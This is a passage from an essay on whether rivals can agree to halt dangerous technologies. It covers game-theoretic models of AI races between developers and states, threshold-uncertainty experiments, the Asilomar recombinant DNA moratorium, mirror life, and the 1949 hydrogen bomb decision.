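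Warnings are weak evidence of this, because every developer gains when its rival stops, even if it plans to continue scaling. The optimist therefore has reason to suspect that the cautious developer is trying to scare it out of the market. Evidence that both can check would be more convincing, as would a costly step by the cautious developer, such as delaying its own product.

Adding developers makes agreement harder. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of badly underestimating a danger, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. With ten developers, the chance is 65%. Real developers read much of the same research, so their mistakes are not independent, but it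 would be no better if they all made the same mistake.

### Racing by cutting safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, in which teams choose how careful to be but not whether to build. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

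A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would want to change its own choice given the others' choices.

They solve the model for three states of knowledge. The table shows what their formulas give in a few cases with *µ* set to 2, which makes the range of capability twice as wide as the range of safety.

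| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk here, and so does adding teams, with one exception. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can make the outcome safer, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

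Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams have less reason to cut safety when they know nothing about capability, their own or others'. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Teams that know nothing about capability can't tell whether the race is close, and cutting a little safety will probably not change who wins.

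This is consistent with the lesson that foresight must be shared, because the two findings concern different knowledge. The teams in the model all agree on how dangerous low safety is, and knowing who is ahead hurts them. Ideally, developers would share evidence of danger without revealing their lead, but this is difficult in practice. A test showing that a new model can break into computer networks, for example, is evidence of both the danger and the developer's lead.

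The model also can't represent a developer choosing to stop. Every race in it produces a winner, and at full enmity a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory. If a disaster can be much worse than losing, stopping together can become stable, as in the two-developer example above 10%.

### When the racers are states

Recent work applies the same reasoning to the United States and China. It is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking, or superintelligence, which would be far better than people. A company left behind loses customers, whereas a state might fear for its independence.

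In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin by granting supporters of a race four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, a nation's security depends on who gets it, and some rival is racing or probably will. On the usual view, this situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gets a payoff of 4 from racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does.

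They then revise the figures one at a time. First they cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste raises several risks, including loss of control, misuse and war. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Next they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not dominate. Rivals could steal the model or sabotage the project, and a small lead might not bring military superiority. Finally they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the risks and bring other benefits. Each state now prefers restraint if the other shows it, which makes this an assurance game.

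Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to look only at the order of the payoffs, but that order rests on their own judgement. Their last revision to the payoffs decides the outcome, because before it, a state whose rival held back did equally well by racing or holding back. Someone who thinks cooperation between these two governments would achieve little could reject that revision and accept the others. Even in the final version, a state whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, but they argue that no rival is certain to race and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so.

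The payoffs leave out their argument about safety research. Much of that research aims to detect when a model has become dangerous, and the warning has little value to a developer that can't stop. A race also leaves less time for this research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study models at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) formally model two states' choice between racing and pausing. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The 15% is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are uncertain. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from losing control, measured on the same scale. *W*, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*. The model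 also includes the capability gap between the states and a measure of technological uncertainty, *σ*. When *σ* is small, a slight lead almost guarantees victory.

Four outcomes are possible, depending on these quantities:

- In "Preemption", both states race. This is most likely when they are closely matched and put a low cost on losing control.
- In "Trust", each will pause if the other does, but not otherwise. This is the assurance game.
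- In "Safe Harmony", both pause, and neither needs reassurance.
- In "Subversion", the leading state pauses while the one behind races to overtake it.

For evenly matched states with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, the formulas make a mutual pause stable when *C* is above about 1.6. The pause depends on trust until *C* reaches about 8.9, above which each state would pause even if its rival raced. Lowering *W* to 0.7 reduces these thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a smaller prize makes restraint easier, as in the two-developer example.

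Subversion bears on the best argument for racing first. Rendall and colleagues describe a proposal by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that the United States should build a healthy lead and spend part of it on safety when the danger is greatest. In the model, a state far enough ahead does prefer to pause, but this may not make the world safe because the other state may race anyway. With *σ* at 0.1 and a capability gap of 0.3, for example, the leader would win about 95% of the time if both paused. But if *C* is below about 3.9, the other state races, which raises its own chance of winning from 5% to 18%.

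The model makes pausing more attractive by assuming that when both states pause, one of them still goes on to win safely, so evenly matched states each keep a 50% chance of the full prize. That assumption describes careful development better than a halt. If a joint pause produced no winner and was worth 0 to both states, a state with *W* at 1 would keep to it only when *C* exceeded about 5.7, rather than 1.6.

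Roussel and colleagues conclude that a pause could be in a state's self-interest and that rising concern is bringing this closer. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes since 2023, but this evidence shows concern more clearly than willingness to give anything up. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would follow human intentions. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states agree on *C*. They leave differing beliefs to future work, so their result doesn't cover an optimistic state facing a cautious rival.

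Rendall and colleagues make their argument without a formal model. They assume that AGI may arrive within decades or sooner, that superintelligence could follow quickly, and that unsafe development is faster than safe development. From this they derive three risks of a race: the United States could lose, the race could lead to war, and humanity could lose control of the winner's AI. Part of the danger of war is that a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack first out of fear, even if the expectation is wrong.

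Loss of control is the risk that most changes states' incentives, because it makes winning the race dangerous too. No state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to share safety methods. Rendall and colleagues think such sharing could work even where limits on capability fail. They also doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, and fear that American talk of a race could start one.

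Leonard Dung is an author of all three of these works on states, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. They still show that racing isn't always the rational choice, even for a selfish state. Whether racing is rational today depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

### Known and unknown danger points

Laboratory experiments give some evidence of how people behave when they must cooperate to avoid a disaster. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played a game in groups of ten for real money. The game represented cutting greenhouse gas emissions, though the students didn't know that.

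Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip a player bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, every member lost a large sum. Before buying, the players announced a target for the group and a pledge of their own, neither of them binding.

In the basic version, the group needed to buy 150 chips, and each player lost €15 if it fell short. Eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In a second version, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups avoided it. When players knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed, and groups bought 77 chips on average, compared with 151 in the basic version. Ten more groups faced both an unknown threshold and an unknown loss. Of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold, 16 were certain to suffer the loss. The other four had at least an 80% chance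 of suffering it, and all four did.

The players in those groups talked as if they would cooperate. They proposed targets averaging about 166 chips, higher than those proposed by players who knew the threshold. But 82% of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged when only the threshold was unknown, and 75% did so when the loss was unknown too. With a known threshold, 98% bought at least as many as they had pledged. The two groups that failed in the basic version did so because one player in each bought far fewer chips than promised.

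The incentives explain the collapse. If a group needs exactly 150 chips and the others have bought 135, the last player can save €15 by spending €6 on 15 chips. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The chip costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to its buyer (€0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05). It is worth €2 to the whole group, so the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

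Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation fails. Their theory predicted that it would fail once the range of uncertainty exceeded 15.8 chips. Below that, an extra chip is worth more to the buyer than it costs. They compared five versions of the game, with ten groups of ten in each.

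| Required number of chips | What happened in ten groups | Players who kept their pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 8 avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 made sure of avoiding it, 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 1 lowered the chance of disaster, by 7% | 18% |

Cooperation mostly survived when the threshold was uncertain by 5 chips either way and failed when it was uncertain by 10. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same games. The three rows between them are the new evidence, and they fit the prediction closely. Better measurement of a danger may therefore not improve cooperation until the measurement is very precise.

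Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, describes the favourable case as one where nature enforces the agreement. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later review of threshold experiments, reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, though often not enough to prevent disaster.

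AI developers' situation is closer to the uncertain versions of the game, since they forecast dangerous abilities badly. In the experiments, though, ten students who stood to lose a few euros had to spend enough between them to avoid disaster, whereas one AI developer might cause a disaster alone.

Suppose the two developers don't know where the danger point is, and disaster is equally likely to come at any of the next 50 small steps of scaling. Each step has the payoffs given earlier, and the developers judge each one separately. The first step carries a 2% risk, so both prefer to race. They still prefer to race through step 25, by which point the total chance of disaster is 50%. For the next 15 steps they would rather stop together, but each still gains by going on, and the total chance of disaster reaches 80%. If they had known the exact step, each would have needed only 7% confidence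 that the other would stop before it in order to stop too. Narrowing the range to fewer than ten steps would also have put them in an assurance game from the start.

Uncertainty has the opposite effect in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Raising *σ* from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable from about 1.6 to 0.8. They interpret *σ* as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that such doubt makes a pause easier to sustain. In the equations, a higher *σ* reduces what a state gains by cutting corners. A state that races while an equal rival pauses wins 82% of the time when *σ* is 0.1 and 68% when it is 0.2.

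The two results are compatible, because one kind of uncertainty weakens the fear of disaster and the other weakens the temptation to race. But the second result depends on the model's assumption that somebody always wins, even after a joint pause. If a joint pause produced no winner, the threshold of 5.7 would not depend on *σ*. Doubt about feasibility has no effect in the two-developer example either, if it reduces the chances of success and disaster in the same proportion. Such doubt favours stopping when a developer must pay for the attempt whether or not it works, but then the developer stops mainly to save money.

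## Biologists who stopped first: recombinant DNA and mirror life

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, cooperation usually collapsed when students didn't know where the danger point was. Molecular biologists knew even less about the danger they faced in 1974, when a group of them asked colleagues around the world to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments, yet their colleagues complied. Fifty years later, another group of biologists asked their colleagues not to create mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody yet knows how to make.

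### The experiment that Paul Berg put off

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was learning to do this with SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in laboratory animals. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts how this work alarmed Robert Pollack, a colleague at Cold Spring Harbor. Pollack feared that the virus's tumour genes could get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists grow in laboratories and that also lives in the human gut.

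Berg hadn't planned to put the new molecules into bacteria, but he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe, so he held off. He also knew that many people entering the field were biochemists who treated viruses as chemical reagents and lacked the safety habits of microbiologists. In January 1973 he held a conference on laboratory hazards at Asilomar, on the Californian coast.

Other researchers were moving faster. By that summer Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had built a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium) with genes for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline, and it worked in *E. coli*. Several scientists who met at a conference soon afterwards asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. According to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, his study group included Boyer and Cohen, so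 the two whose experiment had prompted the request helped write the response.

That response was a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would attach DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid. For experiments joining animal DNA to bacterial plasmids, they asked only that scientists think carefully first. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of this research, to study the hazards and draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

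The letter is good evidence of foresight because the scientists who signed it wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They acknowledged that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait and that scientists might abandon others. Several of them had unpublished results from the same line of research, so they would share the sacrifice they were asking for. But they were also ahead of most of the field, and a general halt would stop others from overtaking them.

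### Matching containment to risk

The international meeting took place at Asilomar in February 1975. Time's *Doomsday* puts the number of scientists there at 134, and the National Library of Medicine puts it at 150. A group of lawyers warned the scientists about their legal responsibilities if an accident occurred. The participants agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards.

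*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) says that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and describes four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
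| Low | Joining DNA from species that don't normally exchange genes, with no sign of added danger | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Most work with DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could produce a severe threat to health or the environment | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

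Precautions against escape included biological as well as physical barriers. Researchers could breed bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and Berg and colleagues expected these strains to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Participants agreed to share them freely. A few experiments remained off limits because no available containment seemed good enough. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

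Berg and colleagues wanted safeguards to be strictest at the beginning and to change as evidence came in. AI companies' conditional commitments are also based on the idea that safeguards should increase with the estimated danger.

The NIH guidelines, issued in July 1976, assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment from P1 to P4 and a level of biological containment from EK1 to EK3. EK1 called for a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 called for a weakened strain, of which only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required researchers to check the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

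The NIH eased the rules within a few years, as researchers gained experience and found little danger. Berg and Singer report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that most recombinant DNA experiments were by then unregulated, and that good high schools taught them.

### Why the halt held

Many scientists protested the halt, and some of them doubted that there was any danger. Berg and Singer write that all scientists observed it nonetheless, and the National Library of Medicine agrees. Berg was not a neutral judge of his own initiative, but neither account names anyone who broke the halt.

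The halt required little of scientists. It covered two types of experiment in a field about two years old, and only a few groups had the skills to do them. It lasted seven months, from the letter to the Asilomar meeting, and scientists knew from the start that it would be reconsidered at a meeting. Someone who disagreed could wait, argue in person and expect to return to work. A permanent ban would have given the same person more reason to defy it or fight it politically.

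There was also little money to lose. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that the technique had no practical application yet. Useful products became common only after the mid-1980s. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, a year after Asilomar. If the alarm had come five years later, investors would have been waiting for results.

Biologists did compete for credit, and one who broke the halt might have made a discovery. But claiming credit for it would have required publishing, which would have exposed the breach to the colleagues who review papers and grant applications. In the repeated version of the two-developer example, cooperation depends on each side seeing what the other did, and academic science made that fairly easy. A company can profit from a secret experiment, which a university biologist usually can't do.

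The NIH's funding probably mattered more after the halt than during it. Federal, state and local legislators proposed laws on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, but according to the National Library of Medicine, none passed. The NIH could still enforce its guidelines because it paid for the vast majority of the research and could withhold support. Scientists were also used to taking guidance from NIH committees.

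The researchers making the decision were also among those at risk. An escaped microbe would probably have infected laboratory staff first, and the lawyers at Asilomar had just explained who might be liable for an accident. Of the three claims about scale, this case partly fits the one about damage to the researchers' own aims, so it is weaker evidence that people will stop when all the harm falls on strangers.

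### Needless or prudent?

The harm that biologists feared from recombinant DNA never appeared. Berg and Singer write that by 1995 researchers had carried out "literally millions of experiments" without any documented hazard to public health. They accept that the scientists who had seen no risk were right.

The halt was not necessarily a mistake, even if the danger turned out not to exist. In 1974 nobody had the data to know which side was right, and most researchers lost less than a year finding out. The good safety record of the first few years is weak evidence against precautions, because researchers were working under them. The later record is much stronger evidence, because it includes a vast number of experiments with few or no special controls. The best defence of Asilomar is that its rules could be relaxed once the evidence came in.

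But not every rule was relaxed. Berg and Singer complain that government agencies kept judging the products of recombinant DNA by special standards. In 1995, a crop plant with a few known genetic changes still faced stricter requirements than one from traditional breeding, which was likely to contain many unknown changes. If Berg and Singer are right, the alarm created burdens that lasted long after the halt ended.

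Critics also objected to the organisers' decision to set aside the ethics of altering plants, animals and people. Berg and Singer explain that there wasn't enough time at Asilomar and that such uses were still speculative. This is a reasonable defence of a four-day meeting, and the narrow agenda made agreement easier. But it also meant that the scientists who wanted to resume the work decided which harms to consider. Berg and Singer say that scientists benefited from their caution, partly because it helped them avoid restrictive national laws.

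The meeting also left out weapons, an omission that looks worse in hindsight. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but during the 1970s it secretly built up a large weapons programme. Its scientists went on to use genetic engineering to make disease-causing bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which was close to the first type of experiment that Berg's group had asked everyone to defer. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Most of the genetic work came after the halt had ended, so it isn't evidence that anyone broke the halt, but it shows that a rule that worked among academics, who wanted to publish and feared accidents, did little to restrain a military that wanted dangerous organisms and kept its results secret.

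### One scientist breaks a norm

A single researcher outside a weapons programme can also defeat a norm. In 2015 a committee of UNESCO, the United Nations (UN) cultural agency, urged scientists not to make genetic changes that people would pass on to their descendants, UN News (2015) reported. Many biologists had held the same view for decades. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later.

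Scientists around the world condemned him, and Chinese investigators said he had raised his own money and evaded supervision. In 2019, a court sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made it a crime to implant edited human embryos.

He needed only a small team, widely available tools and willing patients, and he seems to have expected admiration. No funder controlled the work, and scientists had not set a date or agreed on a test for when such births might become acceptable. The punishment may well deter others, but it came after the children were born. The norm could survive this breach because the direct physical risk was limited to three people, which would not be the case with an organism that could spread.

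### What mirror bacteria would be

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Life uses one form almost exclusively, with proteins built from "left-handed" amino acids and DNA built from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra, Crawford et al., 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years.

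The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an opinion article by researchers at the National University of Singapore, explains why mirror bacteria could be dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and they might fail to recognise reversed ones. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might fail to recognise them too. A mirror bacterium could use fewer nutrients, but if it were robust enough to spread anyway, it might cause severe or lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Most existing antibiotics would probably do little against it. Mirror-image antibiotics would be easier to make than a mirror cell, but drugs work much less well without help from the immune system.

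In December 2024 a group of scientists published this argument in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away. Several had seen building a mirror organism as a worthwhile long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds.

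In the case of mirror life, scientists acted unusually early, before anyone could make a mirror bacterium. When Berg's group acted, Cohen and Boyer had already used the recombinant DNA technique. The early timing also makes mirror life a weak test of restraint so far. Some scientists have given up a research goal, but nobody has yet had to refrain from making a mirror bacterium that they were able to make.

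### How strong is the case against mirror life?

John Glass, a synthetic biologist who helped to write the *Science* article, says in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) that "pretty much everyone" agrees that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a poll that suggests less agreement. The organisers of a meeting asked 125 biosafety officers, life scientists, ethicists, policy analysts and congressional staff how risky it would be to create mirror life. About a third (34%) called it very or extremely risky, 27% called it moderately risky and 36% didn't know. Nobody said that it carried no risk. On whether to prohibit research aimed at making mirror organisms, 42% were unsure.

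Some scientists think the alarm goes too far. David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, said the *Science* article gave readers an inflated view of the danger, though he found the technical report more reasoned. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), he wanted more discussion of how the immune system could respond, how complicated it is for a microbe to cause disease, and the many drugs that might help. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports another objection, that calling for moratoriums is unwise so long before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or documented a threat from it.

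These sceptics can cite recombinant DNA as a precedent, since eminent biologists were alarmed then too and the danger turned out to be slight. But biologists learned this by doing the experiments, first under strict containment and later under looser containment. As the Singapore researchers point out, nobody can confirm whether mirror bacteria would spread unchecked or cause deadly infections without creating them. Studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules might raise or lower the estimate of risk, but it can't replace a test of the whole organism.

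A RAND strategy report, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, therefore concludes that rules that adapt to experience offer little protection against mirror life. There may be few reliable warning signs, and containment could become impossible with the first successful experiment. Asilomar worked by starting cautiously and relaxing the rules later, but that approach would have to end before anyone made a living mirror cell.

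Perrin may be right about some of the biology, but that wouldn't change the decision much, because researchers lose so little by giving up mirror life. According to *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, building a mirror organism has no practical benefit. The useful products are individual mirror molecules, which break down slowly in the body and tend not to provoke immune reactions. The drug etelcalcetide, for example, consists almost entirely of "right-handed" amino acids and treats overactive parathyroid glands in dialysis patients. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one such amino acid, and making them doesn't require a mirror cell.

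Mirror life offers so little gain that anyone who believes the warning has no reason to race. If a rival made a mirror bacterium, making a second one would not help. The RAND strategy report lists actors who might go ahead anyway because they reject the evidence of danger, believe they can control the risk, or think they could use mirror life as a weapon. Just one of them could break with the consensus, as He Jiankui did, but with far worse consequences. The report recommends that the United States work with China on shared risk assessments and early norms, and it warns that restraint among allies alone could provoke the competition it is meant to prevent.

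### What funders and governments have done

Much of the official response so far is advice. The UK government's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting in January 2025, and the government's *Mirror life* says participants discussed the need to distinguish mirror components from anything that can copy itself. The published notes were not government policy. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. It also proposed a global forum to define red lines, according to United Nations University. UNESCO's bioethics committee has gone further and called for a worldwide moratorium.

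Funders have more direct power. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several US funders have ruled out research aimed at creating mirror life, or have said that the synthetic biology they support should avoid enabling it. The main British public funder, UKRI, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

The most concrete government measure is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It classes the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research (work that makes a biological agent more harmful) and prohibits federal funding for such research. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

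This is the same kind of leverage the NIH had in 1976, with a similar limit. According to the policy, stopping privately funded research in the United States would need further legislation. Institutions that take federal life sciences money must report dangerous gain-of-function work they fund in other ways, but the policy only encourages those without federal money to adopt equivalent oversight. It also does not restrict most purely computational research. No binding global prohibition exists, so a private laboratory or another government could still go ahead.

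Scientists also disagree about how early to stop. The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some want to draw the line at mirror ribosomes, a possible precursor to mirror life. Ribosomes are the structures in cells that make proteins. Stopping early gives more warning and leaves a defector less finished work to build on, but it also puts more useful research at risk, because work on mirror medicines and synthetic cells relies on the same techniques. Under the American policy, a project that might lead to a prohibited result can still receive federal money if an independent review body finds that it falls outside the ban.

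The time left to settle the question may be shrinking. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported assembling a synthetic cell from non-living chemicals that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. This showed progress in combining the parts of a cell, though the result was not a mirror cell or fully alive. The Singapore researchers also cite a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the path to a mirror bacterium. Each advance like these would make restraint harder, because more people could take the final step.

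## Nuclear arms: the hydrogen bomb built, missile defence limited

Biologists lose little by giving up mirror life, because almost nobody would gain by making it first. A state that gives up a weapon risks more, because a rival that builds it may be able to threaten that state. Twice during the Cold War, American scientists or officials warned that a new weapon would make their country less safe. The United States built the first, the hydrogen bomb, anyway. It agreed with the Soviet Union to limit the second, a system for shooting down missiles, and that agreement lasted thirty years.

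### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond by building a far more powerful weapon, called the "Super". An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. The Super would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose atoms release energy when they fuse. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out programme. Their chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

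The General Advisory Committee (1949) replied on 30 October, and none of the eight members present supported such a programme. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a Super within five years. Once it worked, its makers could enlarge it almost indefinitely by adding deuterium, which was cheap. The version under discussion would be hundreds of times as explosive as existing bombs and would devastate hundreds of square miles. The committee concluded that no one could use such a weapon on military targets alone.

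The members also saw no way to learn whether a design worked without exploding it, so a government couldn't finish the research before deciding whether to build the weapon.

The same report called for more effort on atomic weapons for battlefield use and for studies of how to make more bomb material, so the committee was not asking the United States to disarm. Its members didn't think they were giving up much military strength, because they were unsure whether a Super would destroy a larger area per dollar than atomic bombs could.

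They disagreed about what kind of promise to make. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the Super whatever the Soviet Union did. The six wrote that it "should never be produced", because the danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage and possessing it would turn world opinion against the United States. They also argued that by giving it up, the country could set an example of limiting war.

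The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon in stronger moral terms, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Unlike the majority, who wanted the United States to set an example, they proposed a deal. The president would invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the weapon, and the American commitment would depend on the Soviet response. They thought the pledge would not need inspectors, since instruments would probably detect preparations that led to a test, and the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs. Such a deal could work if each country preferred to stop if the other did, a situation known as an assurance game.

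The majority's promise may have been less absolute than it looked. At the 1954 hearing that cost Oppenheimer his security clearance, he testified that the committee had told the commission its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent". When his questioner read out "should never be produced", Oppenheimer conceded that the committee had opposed the programme itself, not only a crash effort, according to the transcript in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

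### Truman's decision

The five commissioners split three to two against developing the Super at that time. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent their views to President Truman in November as *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). All five accepted that Soviet scientists knew the main ideas and could probably build a Super in about the same time as the Americans. They also accepted that the Super might add little to American striking power by 1956, compared with making more atomic bombs. It might leave the United States more exposed than the Soviet Union, because a ship could deliver a bomb too large for any aircraft.

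Henry Smyth, one of the three opponents, pointed out that a decision to hold back was easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean, who disagreed with the opponents, thought that a public renunciation could give the Soviet Union a monopoly. He also thought it might shake the confidence of America's allies in Western Europe and would have "no good effect on the Kremlin". Dean and his colleague Lewis Strauss wanted the government to approach Moscow secretly about controlling all weapons of mass destruction, and to build the Super if that failed and the military agreed.

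Other supporters were more fatalistic. The physicist Edward Teller had told Fermi in 1945 that scientists could delay the hydrogen bomb by some years but not prevent it. Herbert York, a physicist who later directed a nuclear weapons laboratory, writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that advocates believed the Soviet Union would eventually build the bomb and that going without it would make the United States a second-class power.

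The committee's majority had already replied that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that a large stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate answer to a Soviet hydrogen bomb. It was harder to persuade people of the second claim, because atomic bombs might be enough to deter an attack but not to reassure voters and allies.

On 31 January 1950, Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb without first secretly approaching Moscow. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), he said that work on it would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. By one official's later account, Truman had asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when they said yes, concluded that he had no choice.

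Officially, the first aim was to find out whether the bomb was feasible. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of American strategy that Truman ordered the same day, quoted an earlier warning that a feasibility programme might prejudge more fundamental decisions. The programme probably did, since proving feasibility required a working device. Truman had also ordered work at the same time on ways to deliver the bomb. William Foster, the acting secretary of defence, recalled this order in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* when he later pressed for a greater effort.

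The United States exploded its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952 at Enewetak, a Pacific atoll. The device was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was the size of a small building and too large for any aircraft to carry. Earlier that year, a government panel led by Oppenheimer had suggested postponing the test while the United States explored a mutual ban on testing such weapons, but the government went ahead. Because the United States never proposed a ban to the Soviet Union, the episode provides little evidence on whether a joint halt could have worked.

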